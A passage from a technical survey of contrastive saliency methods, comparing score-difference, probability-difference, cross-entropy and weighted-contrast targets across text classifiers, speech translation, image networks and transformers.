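so subtracting two norms can understate how much a word separates the labels but never overstate it. The extreme case is a two-label classifier whose maps explain probabilities. Its two gradient-norm maps are identical, as the previous section showed, and subtracting them leaves a blank.

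Rescaling is harder to spot, since plotting software often does it to make colours comparable. In the last row, rescaling has turned "film" into evidence against "positive", although the word adds the same amount to both scores. Gu and colleagues rescale on purpose. Their method for image classifiers makes one LRP map for the fact and another for its opposite (by default, all the other labels at once), and propagates the fact's score through the network for both. The two maps then have the same total, so their difference adds up to zero however far ahead the fact was. Finally, they replace all negative values with zero. If "negative" is the opposite in the toy example, only "gorgeous" keeps a nonzero value, 3.29. That may be enough to find the zebra in a photograph, but it wouldn't show a reader of the review that "slow" nearly reversed the decision.

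Comparing ranks is no safer, because a feature can have the same rank for two classes even though the model uses it quite differently for each, as van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*. For example, "but" ranks fourth in both the positive and negative maps when signs are ignored, yet it favours "negative" by 0.4.

Their own solution replaces maps with a small decision tree, trained on examples similar to the one in question to tell the foil from every other class. They report the rules that lead to the foil but not to the actual example. "Why A and not B?" and "Why B and not A?" therefore have different trees, whereas swapping fact and foil in a score difference only reverses every sign.

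### Why a difference of probabilities can hide the foil

Probabilities are easier to read than scores, but subtracting them works badly when the fact is far more probable than the foil. Suppose a classifier with several labels gives the fact a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.001. Masking either of two words lowers the fact to 0.60, but masking word A raises the foil to 0.010, while masking word B lowers it to 0.00067. Only word A matters for the choice between the two labels, because masking it cuts their ratio from 900 to 60. Masking word B lowers both probabilities by about a third, so the ratio hardly moves (from 900 to 896). The difference between the probabilities falls by about 0.3 in both cases, so it fails to distinguish the two words.

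| Change when the word is masked | Word A | Word B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in the fact's probability | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Fall in the probability difference | 0.309 | 0.300 |
| Fall in the relative probability | 0.0153 | 0.0000 |
| Fall in the score difference | 2.71 | 0.005 |

The probability difference barely separates the two words, because the foil's probability is so small that even a tenfold rise hardly changes the difference. Gradients have the same problem, because the gradient of a label's probability contains that probability as a factor. For a foil with probability 0.001, this gradient almost vanishes, so the gradient of the difference is nearly the single-label map.

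The third row uses the fact's share of the probability that the two labels have between them. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* introduced this relative probability as a way to measure the effect of removing information from a classifier. The relative probability depends on the score difference alone, through the same sigmoid function that turns a two-label classifier's single output into a probability:

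$$\frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)}} .$$

The difference between the two labels' scores doesn't depend on the other labels, but the difference between their probabilities does, because a word that takes probability away from a third label can raise $p_a - p_b$ without changing the ratio of $p_a$ to $p_b$.

If one masks words one at a time, their ranking is the same by relative probability as by score difference, because the function above always increases. But the function flattens out at the ends, which is why a fall of 2.71 in the score difference becomes a fall of only 0.0153 in relative probability. Methods that average over many random maskings can therefore rank the words differently depending on which measure they use.

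This problem doesn't arise when there are only two labels. Their probabilities add up to one, so the relative probability equals the fact's probability, and the probability difference always changes by twice as much as the fact's probability. All three quantities therefore give the same map, apart from scale.

### A test on speech translation

The best evidence on the choice between these formulas comes from outside text classification. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that translate spoken English into written French, Italian or Spanish. The English sentence "I am curious" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "curioso" (masculine) or "curiosa" (feminine). The model may base the choice on the speaker's voice. Conti and colleagues wanted to find the parts of the recording that led to one form rather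 than the other, so the form the model wrote is the fact and the other form is the foil.

They divided a picture of the sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, into two to three thousand segments. They then made 20,000 copies of each recording with about half the segments blanked out, and averaged the effect on the output for each segment. For the effect they tried two contrastive formulas. With a tilde for the probabilities after blanking, these are

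$$S_{\text{diff}} = (p_a - \tilde p_a) - (p_b - \tilde p_b), \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} - \frac{\tilde p_a}{\tilde p_a + \tilde p_b}.$$

The probabilities are for whole words, which the model often writes in several pieces. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces can mislead when one form is the beginning of the other. In one sentence the model wrote "studentessa", but multiplication gave it a probability of 0.899, against 0.908 for the masculine "studente". Most of the 0.908 was the probability of "studente" as the start of "studentessa". Correcting for where the word ends reduced the probability of "studente" to 0.004.

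For French, maps from the difference formula had a correlation of 0.93 with maps made without a foil, compared with 0.33 for maps from the relative formula. Across all the models and languages tested, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for the difference formula and from 0.29 to 0.43 for the relative formula. A low correlation shows only that two maps differ, so Conti and colleagues also checked which maps located the cues for gender. They deleted the highest-ranked parts of the recording step by step and examined what the model wrote.

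Coverage is the percentage of cases in which the model still produces one of the two forms after the cues are deleted, and flip rate is the percentage of those cases in which it has switched from the fact to the foil. A good contrastive map should produce a high flip rate without losing much coverage, because deleting the gender cues should change "curiosa" to "curioso" and leave the rest of the meaning intact.

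With the difference formula, deleting just 2 per cent of the recording reduced coverage for French to below 20 per cent. The map had highlighted the sounds that the model needed to produce the word at all. With the relative formula, deleting 20 per cent left coverage above 30 per cent. Deleting the top 5 per cent changed more than 70 per cent of the feminine French words that remained in coverage to masculine ones, and more than 60 per cent in Italian and Spanish.

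Masculine words were harder to flip, and in French their flip rate levelled off at about 30 per cent. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may write the masculine form by default, in which case there is no cue to delete. No saliency map could show such a preference, because it would not belong to any part of the input. However, they call this a conjecture, and the gap was smaller in other models. A second type of model, which was worse at choosing the right gender, had flip rates between 30 and 60 per cent for both forms after 10 per cent of the input was deleted.

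The flip rate counts only cases that remain in coverage, so the 70 per cent is a share of those cases rather than of all the feminine words. Even so, the two measures together are strong evidence against using the difference of probabilities in this setting. Conti and colleagues expect the advantage to extend to other generation tasks, where the fact is often far more probable than the foil, but they leave those tasks and choices other than gender to future work.

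Their result doesn't count against differences of scores. They credit the difference formula to Yin and Neubig, whose formulas apply to any model output and who give the score as an example. They also cite Eberle and colleagues as having noticed the same limitation in text. But Eberle and colleagues subtracted scores, so a foil's very low probability can't have removed it from their calculation, as it would from a difference of probabilities. There must be another reason why their contrastive and single-label maps look alike in some cases.

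The two measures are easy to apply to text classifiers. With three labels, coverage would be the share of reviews that still get either the fact or the foil as their label after a deletion. If deleting the top words in a positive-rather-than-negative map usually changed the label to "neutral", the map would be highlighting the words that make a review opinionated instead of those that make it favourable.

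### Choosing the foil

The calculation accepts any label as the foil, so someone has to choose a sensible one. The easiest choice to automate is the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score. Van der Waa and colleagues use it throughout their tests but warn that it may not be the contrast the user wants. They suggest asking the user, or building a system that learns from feedback which foil people have in mind. Eberle and colleagues also use the runner-up in an example about a nurse's biography. "Worked" was the most important word for the label "nurse" alone, but "abortion" was the most important when "nurse" was compared with the runner-up.

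The runner-up is a good choice for finding out how close a decision was and what decided it. It is less suitable for summarising many texts, because it changes from one text to the next. An average over a thousand positive reviews could mix comparisons with "negative" and "neutral". A word like "but", which has opposite signs in the two comparisons, might then cancel out and seem not to matter.

When a classifier makes a mistake and the right answer is known, the true label is the obvious foil, because the developer wants to know why the classifier said, for example, "positive" when the review is negative. Tan and colleagues ask the same question about language models, where finding the foil is much harder because a correct answer can begin in many ways. They chose the highest-ranked alternative token that led the model to a correct answer when substituted for the wrong one. They also required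 the wrong token's score to be more than 1 higher than the alternative's (a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1), partly because running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift scores by up to about 0.5. Only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a pair that met these conditions. Even for those pairs, they found the maps informative in some cases but not in others.

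A text classifier chooses from a short list of labels that includes the true one, so most of this difficulty goes away. The threshold still matters, though. The toy review's lead of 0.6 over "negative" would have fallen below it, and in a real network a lead that small might partly reflect rounding. But raising the threshold excludes more close decisions, which are often the ones people want explained.

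Customers and readers have their own foil, the label they expected. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* warns that this may differ from the foil the explanation uses, and recommends stating which one is used. Its example is a short biography that mentions a medical centre and the specialty "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery", and that a classifier might label "dentist". Almost any medical word distinguishes a dentist from an accountant, but most of those words apply equally to a surgeon, so a classifier has to rely much more on "Oral" when the foil is "surgeon". A reader who wonders why the person isn't a surgeon would therefore learn little from a comparison with an accountant.

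Yin and Neubig give a similar example from a language model, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours it over "walking". In the toy review, a reader who has "negative" in mind but is shown the comparison with "neutral" would conclude that "but" and "film" both favoured the positive label. That is true for the comparison with "neutral" but false for the one with "negative", and the reader could not tell from the map which comparison it shows unless the caption names the foil.

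If nobody knows which foil the user has in mind, one can fix a word, or some other feature of the input, and rank the possible foils by how much that feature helped the fact against each of them, as *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* proposes. For "film" in the toy review, "neutral" comes first with 0.8 and "negative" last with zero. This takes one extra subtraction when there are three labels. When there are hundreds, the ranking also shows whether a word that seems decisive against the runner-up matters against any of the other labels.

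## How contrastive saliency was built for image classifiers

Image classifiers often choose among hundreds of labels, many of them for things that look alike, such as two species of gull. It is therefore natural to ask why a classifier chose one label rather than another, and computer vision researchers have developed several ways to answer this with saliency maps. They built these methods on convolutional networks, which preserve the positions of things in a picture more strictly than transformers do.

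### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture. Each filter responds to one pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the pattern occurs in each place. Later layers apply further filters to these maps, so they respond to more complex patterns, such as an ear rather than an edge. Each cell in these later maps still corresponds roughly to one part of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used this correspondence to show which parts of a picture matter for a label.

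Their method starts from the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of the last convolutional layer. It computes the gradient of a label score $z_t$ with respect to every cell of every map, and averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative cells to zero:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \lambda_k A^k\Big).$$

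$Z$ is the number of cells in a map. If one feature map responds to stripes and another to trunks, the first should get a positive weight for "zebra" and the second a negative one. For VGG-16, a widely used image network, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which the software enlarges and lays over the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative cells to zero because those cells probably belong to other labels, and without this step the maps were worse at locating objects. But answering a contrastive question also requires the evidence for other labels. Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a "counterfactual" version that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the label. Both versions use only one label's score, so neither compares that label with a foil.

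In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, too slightly for people to notice, until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" had fallen to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog. The researchers count this as robustness, but it also means that someone looking at the map could not tell whether VGG-16 had chosen "boxer".

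Single-label maps can still reveal what a classifier uses to separate two labels. When Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on new pictures from 82 to 90 per cent.

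The maps are less useful when two labels compete for the same object. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, give the example of a screwdriver that a network labelled "screwdriver" with probability 0.49 and "syringe" with 0.38. The two Grad-CAM maps were almost identical, and a person could hardly have told which map belonged to which label. When Xie and colleagues contrasted the labels, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

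### The zebra and the elephant

Layer-wise relevance propagation has this problem even when the objects are in different places. Gu and colleagues applied it to VGG-16's classification of a picture of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for the two labels were nearly the same, and each highlighted both animals. In other pictures, even a map for ten randomly chosen labels looked much like the map for the top label.

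Gu and colleagues trace this to how the network processes the picture. Many of its units output zero when their input is negative, and its pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region. Relevance can flow back only through the active units and the values kept by pooling. For a given picture, these paths are the same whichever label is explained, so relevance from either label reaches much the same pixels, in somewhat different amounts.

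Their remedy is the subtraction described in the previous section, which compares these amounts. They build the map for the opposite of "zebra" in two ways:

- The first spreads the zebra's score evenly over all 999 other labels and propagates it from there. "Elephant" gets the same share as "golf ball".
- The second keeps the zebra's output unit but reverses the sign of every weight leading into it. Because the propagation rule follows only positive weights, relevance now flows to the patterns that had counted against "zebra".

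Both versions picked out the right animal, even in a picture of two mixed herds. But neither lets the user name a foil. The first contrasts "zebra" with everything else at once, and the second doesn't use the other labels' weights.

Gu and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than their pictures. In one test, they replaced a small patch around the highest point of each map with average pixel values and recorded how far the label's own output fell. On VGG-16 it fell by 0.371 for ordinary LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. The largest fall, 0.448, came from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that Gu and colleagues describe as unable to separate labels. It could score highest because the test ignores the other labels' outputs, so a patch that supports "zebra" and "elephant" equally does as well as one that supports only "zebra". The contrastive versions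 also beat ordinary LRP at locating the labelled object, but Gu and colleagues concede that similar labels still get similar maps.

### A loss between the fact and the foil

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the foil. Its main example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird that resembles a flamingo. Grad-CAM highlights the spoonbill's body for "spoonbill", while the paper's map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights its neck, which is shorter and less curved than a flamingo's.

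They get this map by calculating the training loss with the foil as the correct label. Training on that loss would make the network more likely to call the spoonbill a flamingo, so its gradient indicates which features count against that label. They use this gradient in Grad-CAM instead of the score's gradient.

For classifiers the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the foil's probability. With $a$ for the fact and $b$ for the foil,

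$$J_b = -\log p_b = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_b,$$

$$\nabla J_b = \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j - \nabla z_b = \sum_{j\neq b} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_b).$$

If the classifier is confident, $p_a$ is close to one and the other probabilities are close to zero. Only one term of the sum is then left, and

$$\nabla J_b \approx \nabla z_a - \nabla z_b .$$

This is the gradient of the score difference. With a less confident classifier, the loss also compares the foil with labels that nobody asked about. The toy review, whose positive label has a probability of only 0.62, shows how much this can matter (all values are gradient times input):

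| Foil | Target | film | gorgeous | but | slow |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| negative | score difference | 0.00 | 3.00 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| negative | cross-entropy | −0.03 | 1.88 | −0.27 | −1.29 |
| neutral | score difference | 0.80 | 2.50 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| neutral | cross-entropy | 0.77 | 1.38 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

When the foil is "negative", the loss gives nearly the same map as the score difference, but on a smaller scale. When the foil is "neutral", "slow" almost disappears from the map. The word counts against "positive" in the comparison with "neutral", but the loss also compares "negative" with "neutral", and there "slow" has the opposite effect. The map therefore comes closer to explaining why the review is not neutral, whichever other label it gets.

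The foil also has to be close enough to the fact to be informative. Prabhushankar and colleagues made maps for a picture of a bull mastiff with each of the 999 other labels as the foil. Most of these maps were alike, because a dog's face distinguishes it equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. The maps highlighted a specific detail only when the foil was a similar breed. With a boxer as the foil, that detail was the snout. These maps are illustrations, and the paper has no measurements of whether the network relied on the highlighted parts.

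For networks that output a single number, such as a picture's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they use the squared error instead. If the output is $f$ and the foil is another value $Q$, the gradient is $2(f-Q)\nabla f$, so the foil can change the strength and sign of the map but not which parts stand out. However, in their example, a lighthouse photograph rated 0.58, the maps for foils of 0.75 and 1 highlight different areas. This is possible because the network rates the picture patch by patch, so each patch can have its own scaling factor.

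### Weighted contrast

Wang and Wang set out to explain why a picture got one label rather than any of the others. They identify two existing ways to do this. Mean contrast subtracts the average of all the other labels' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the runner-up's map. Their own proposal, **weighted contrast**, subtracts every other label's map in proportion to that label's share of the remaining probability:

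$$C_t = S(z_t) - \sum_{j\neq t} r_j\,S(z_j), \qquad r_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}.$$

In the toy review, "negative" has a weight of 0.89 and "neutral" 0.11. Weighted contrast gives "film" 0.09, "gorgeous" 2.95, "but" −0.33 and "slow" −1.87. These scores are close to the map for "positive rather than negative".

For gradients, this is the same as explaining the fact's probability, apart from scale. The probability's gradient, given earlier, is $p_t$ times the sum of the terms $p_j(\nabla z_t-\nabla z_j)$ for all the other labels. Since each $p_j$ equals $(1-p_t)\,r_j$ and the weights $r_j$ add up to one, this becomes

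$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} r_j\nabla z_j\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the weighted contrast. In the toy review, the factor in front of it is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Multiplying this factor by the weighted contrast for "gorgeous", 2.95, gives 0.69, the word's value in the map of the positive probability.

One backward pass from the probability replaces a separate pass for every label. This also works for Grad-CAM if one omits the step that sets negative cells to zero, as Wang and Wang do. It does not hold exactly for integrated gradients, because the probabilities, and therefore the weights, change along the line from the reference input to the actual one. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, had already started LRP from the gradient of the probability, but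 Wang and Wang consider that choice insufficiently justified.

One can also get the weighted contrast without the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$, by explaining the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{z_j}.$$

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tested this log-odds target in Grad-CAM (with a constant added, which does not affect the gradient), along with the mean and max versions. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, the mean version's maps were almost indistinguishable from those of ordinary Grad-CAM. With all maps scaled from 0 to 1, their average squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM was below 0.001, compared with 0.006 to 0.085 for the log-odds version and 0.031 to 0.094 for the max version.

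Piland and colleagues count this similarity in favour of the mean because they want a substitute for Grad-CAM that is harder to manipulate, but it is a drawback for answering a contrastive question. Wang and Wang also found that mean contrast barely changed the map, probably because subtracting the mean has little effect on the score when there are many labels. If the scores of all $C$ labels add up to zero, a property that training tends to preserve in the last layer, the mean of the other scores is $-z_t/(C-1)$. Subtracting it from $z_t$ gives $z_t \cdot C/(C-1)$. This doubles the score when there are two labels, as a full comparison should, but multiplies it by only 1.001 when there are 1,000.

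Weighted contrast avoids this dilution, but its foil is still a mixture that the user did not choose. Xie and colleagues describe a picture of several instruments for which a network gave "cello" 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081 and "violin" 0.021. A weighted contrast for "cello" would give "acoustic guitar" half of the weight and "violin" only 13 per cent, even though the guitar is a separate object in the picture and "violin" is the main alternative label for the cello itself. Xie and colleagues therefore group labels that a network often confuses, then contrast the labels within each group and, separately, the groups with each other. *CASE* (2025) also uses labels that the network often confuses with the fact as foils, but it removes the part of the fact's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of those labels.

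Wang and Wang note that their method works with any subset of labels. If the subset contains only the fact and one foil, the result is the difference between their scores. They include more labels because max contrast can miss a third likely label. In one bird picture, the head supported both the top label, "groove billed ani", and the third, "shiny cowbird". Only the weighted map showed that the head supported "shiny cowbird" more.

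### Testing weighted contrast

In their first experiment, Wang and Wang used nine convolutional networks and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction that, according to an explanation, favoured a target label, then measured the label's score, its probability and the network's accuracy. Changes based on weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy most. A higher score did not reliably come with a higher probability or higher accuracy.

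In the second experiment, they fine-tuned VGG-16 on pictures of similar things, such as 200 species of bird or 196 models of car. They kept only the parts of a picture with positive values, or only those with negative values, and blurred or blanked out the rest. They then measured the relative probability of the top two labels, using only pictures in which the second label had a probability above 0.1.

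*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated both experiments and tried vision transformers. The table gives the results for birds with Grad-CAM and blurring. In both studies the relative probabilities started at about 0.71 for the top label and 0.29 for the second.

| Label explained | Parts kept | Wang and Wang, score | Wang and Wang, weighted | Eriksson and colleagues, score | Eriksson and colleagues, weighted |
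|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| top | positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| top | negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| second | positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| second | negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The difference between the two methods is clearest for the second label. Keeping the parts that weighted contrast marked as favouring this label made it much more probable than the top label, while keeping those marked by the single-label map left it less probable. Keeping the parts that the single-label map marked as counting against the second label should have lowered its relative probability, but raised it from 0.29 to about 0.4. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the advantage of weighted contrast does not come from blurring a larger area.

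They had more trouble with the details of the first experiment. Wang and Wang had printed a limit of 0.001 on the change to each pixel, but told them that the real limit was 0.003. The equation that enforced the limit was also wrong. It allowed values between $\min(x-\epsilon, 0)$ and $\max(x+\epsilon, 1)$, a range at least as wide as the whole scale from black to white. The corrected version restricts each pixel to

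$$\max(x^0-\epsilon,\,0)\ \le\ x\ \le\ \min(x^0+\epsilon,\,1),$$

where $x^0$ is the original pixel and $\epsilon$ is the limit. With these corrections the results agreed with the published ones, apart from small numerical differences. Max contrast also raised the probability and the accuracy, whereas mean contrast, like the plain gradient, mainly raised the score.

The heatmaps matched less well. Wang and Wang claimed that single-label maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in every picture they show. They suspect the two groups drew the maps differently, but they could not check because the original paper does not describe the procedure. They did confirm that single-label maps for the top two labels look alike, while the weighted maps are almost complementary.

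Eriksson and colleagues also object that all the results use probability as the measure of success, which favours a method that explains probability. This objection is nearly decisive for the first experiment. If every pixel may change by the same small amount, following the sign of the probability's gradient is, to a first approximation, the best way to raise the probability, so the experiment confirms the mathematics more than it tests the explanation. The masking results are better evidence because masking removes large parts of a picture, and a gradient is not guaranteed to predict the effect of such a large change.

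They also found that the contrast nearly vanishes when one label dominates. They repeated the masking test on pictures whose second label had a probability below 0.1. Keeping the positive parts and blurring the rest left the top label at 0.981 with the single-label map and 0.979 with the weighted one. For the negative parts, the figures were 0.442 and 0.351, a smaller gap than before.

They suggest several reasons, which have different consequences for text. One is that probability gradients fade when the classifier is confident. This fades the whole map evenly, so rescaling the map or explaining the log-odds solves it. The other reasons concern the contrast itself. When hundreds of labels share a tiny remainder of probability, their maps may largely cancel each other out, and a dominant label's map also tends to be three or four times as strong as the others. With only two labels, there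 is one other map to subtract and nothing to cancel it, so the weighted contrast equals the score difference however confident the classifier is.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that a contrast would be useful even when the classifier is certain, if it has made a mistake and someone wants to compare the wrong label with the right one. This comparison requires naming the right label as the foil, because that label may have almost no weight in the mixture.

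### Why not another label, and how to get one

Wang and Wang compared their method with mean and max contrast but not with most other contrastive methods. Eriksson and colleagues report that Wang and Wang defended this during peer review by saying that many of those methods answer a different question. Weighted contrast is meant to explain why a picture got one label and not others, whereas the other methods show how to change the picture so that it gets another label. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction between "discriminative" explanations, which point to evidence in the input that favours one label over another, and "counterfactual" ones, which identify the changes needed to switch labels.

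When a bank refuses a loan, a discriminative explanation might give the applicant's low income as the main reason for refusal rather than approval, while a counterfactual explanation would give the income at which the bank would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses a similar example and combines the two approaches for images. To explain why a classifier chose "hummingbird" rather than "nightingale", the method alters the picture slightly to lower the hummingbird score and raise the nightingale score, while keeping the other scores as steady as possible. It makes a Grad-CAM-style map for "nightingale" before and after the change. Two further maps show which areas became more important for "nightingale" and which became less important.

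Eriksson and colleagues accept Wang and Wang's defence, but it does not cover the cross-entropy loss of Prabhushankar and colleagues, which is also used to find evidence in an unchanged picture that favours the fact over a foil. The two questions are also not entirely separate in practice, since Wang and Wang's first experiment used their explanations to change pictures and measured how much the labels' probabilities changed.

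## What goes wrong when image methods are applied to text transformers

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks because each cell of a late feature map still corresponds to one part of the image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, warns that a method designed for one architecture may not transfer directly to another. Transformers seem to offer a similar correspondence for text, since every token keeps its own vector from the first layer to the last (twelve layers in standard-size BERT, the transformer used in most of the experiments below). Each word can therefore be coloured according to its vector, but text transformers present seven obstacles, some of which harm a comparison with a foil more than they harm a single-label map.

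### Vectors that drift away from their words

The first obstacle is that attention mixes the positions. Leaving out some details, a layer computes the new vector of token $i$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{l}\, V h_j^{l-1},$$

where the $\alpha_{ij}^{l}$ are the attention weights and $V$ is a matrix of learned weights. The first term, called the skip connection, copies the token's own vector from the layer below. The sum adds information from all the tokens. In the toy review, "slow" can take in part of "gorgeous" in the first layer and pass it on in the second to any token that attends to "slow". A late-layer map that highlights "slow" may therefore be highlighting something that came from "gorgeous".

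*AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that about three times as much information in BERT flows through the skip connections as through attention. But attention mixes information between tokens at every layer, and the effect compounds. If three quarters of every vector came straight from the layer below, only about 3 per cent of a vector in the twelfth layer would have come straight up from its own token. This is a crude estimate, since attention can also bring a token's information back to it. The usual fix is to combine maps from all the layers, because the early vectors are still close to their own words.

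The second obstacle arises when the classifier reads only one vector. Many BERT classifiers take the final vector of a marker at the start of the text, known as CLS, and ignore the other final vectors. In the simplest design, the label score is $z_a = w_a \cdot h_{\text{CLS}}^{L} + b_a$, so

$$\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial h_{\text{CLS}}^{L}} = w_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial h_i^{L}} = 0 \ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

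The classifier does not use the words' last-layer vectors, so multiplying each token's last-layer vector by its own gradient gives every word a score of zero. Grad-CAM's original formula first averages the gradients over positions, and the result then depends on whether the software includes the marker in that average. If it leaves the marker out, the map is blank. If it includes the marker, a word in a text of $T$ tokens gets $w_a \cdot h_i^{L}/T$, so the map highlights words whose final vectors resemble the label's weights, even though the classifier does not use those vectors.

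Qiang and colleagues show a heatmap for "i do not like this movie" in which every score in BERT's last layer is 0.00. They take this as a sign that vectors in deep layers carry similar information. But if the classifier uses only the [CLS] marker's vector, the words' scores in that layer must be zero whatever their own vectors contain.

Taking the gradients one or more layers earlier fixes this, because the word vectors there can still affect the marker through attention. Classifiers that average all the final vectors don't need this fix, because their gradient at every token is $w_a/T$, or $(w_a - w_b)/T$ for a score difference. The mixing of positions is still a problem for them.

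### Attention maps that ignore the label

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is an attempt to undo the mixing. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. Rollout averages them into one matrix $A^l$ per layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{l} = \tfrac12\,(A^{l} + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

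Suppose a two-layer network processes three tokens, the marker, "gorgeous" and "slow". In the second layer, the marker's weights after adding the skip connection are 0.5 for itself, 0.1 for "gorgeous" and 0.4 for "slow". Judged by this layer alone, "slow" seems four times as important as "gorgeous". But in the first layer, 0.4 of the vector for "slow" came from "gorgeous" and 0.6 from itself, while 0.1 of the vector for "gorgeous" came from "slow" and 0.9 from itself. Rollout therefore gives the two words equal scores, with 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.25 for "gorgeous" and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.25 for "slow".

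The third obstacle is that rollout, like raw attention, does not take the label into account. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, tested for this by making maps for two labels of the same text and correlating their token rankings. On four sets of English reviews, the correlations were 1.00 for raw attention and rollout, so the label made no difference. They were between 0.86 and 0.96 for an older form of LRP that stops at the last layer, and between 0.53 and 0.73 for one that runs through the whole network. This resembles the zebra and elephant problem, in which relevance from either label flowed along much the same paths.

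Several other methods scored below 0.05, but this result is weaker than it seems because the published formula correlates lists of token positions, not the ranks of the tokens. Exactly opposite maps therefore score around zero, as unrelated maps do, and signed methods often produce opposite maps when there are only two labels.

The common repair is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the label score with respect to that weight. Averaged over the $H$ heads, this gives

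$$\bar A^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial A^{l,h}} \odot A^{l,h},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Gradient-weighted rollout then multiplies these matrices together instead of the plain ones. Replacing $z_a$ with $z_a - z_b$ brings in a foil. Another repair gives every label its own marker, so that attention itself differs between labels. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes this design for images, but it has to be built into the model and trained, so it can't explain a classifier that someone already has.

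Eriksson and colleagues tried Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout on a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. They fine-tuned it on Food-101, a set of food photographs. For Grad-CAM, they treated the output of a late attention block as a set of feature maps. Most of the results bore no relation to the picture, which they attribute mainly to the mixing of positions. The few good maps came from whichever block gave a coherent result for that picture, so a user would have to know what the map should look like before choosing the block.

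Gradient-weighted rollout did better. For a picture of pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one label and the rice for the other, and taking the gradient from the probability (weighted contrast) made the maps more detailed. In a picture where one label dominated and many others had about 5 per cent each, weighted contrast made little difference. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that weighted contrast generalises to vision transformers, but they showed only a few selected pictures and did not repeat the masking test they had run on the convolutional network. The experiment shows that one can calculate the contrast for a transformer, but not that the maps are faithful.

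### Clipping away the foil

Another obstacle is that many attention methods set negative values to zero, a practice inherited from Grad-CAM. Grad-SAM, for example, replaces negative gradients with zero, multiplies the gradients by their attention weights, and averages the products over all heads and layers. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that accumulated negative gradients would otherwise cancel positive influence in the average.

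If the target is $z_a - z_b$, an attention link with a negative gradient favours the foil, label $b$. Clipping negative values to zero removes these links from the explanation, just as it removed "slow" from the toy review's contrastive map earlier.

Eriksson and colleagues removed the clipping from both of their methods. If the software doesn't allow this, one can run Grad-SAM twice, swapping fact and foil the second time, and subtract the second map from the first. For any gradient $g$,

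$$\max(0, g) - \max(0, -g) = g,$$

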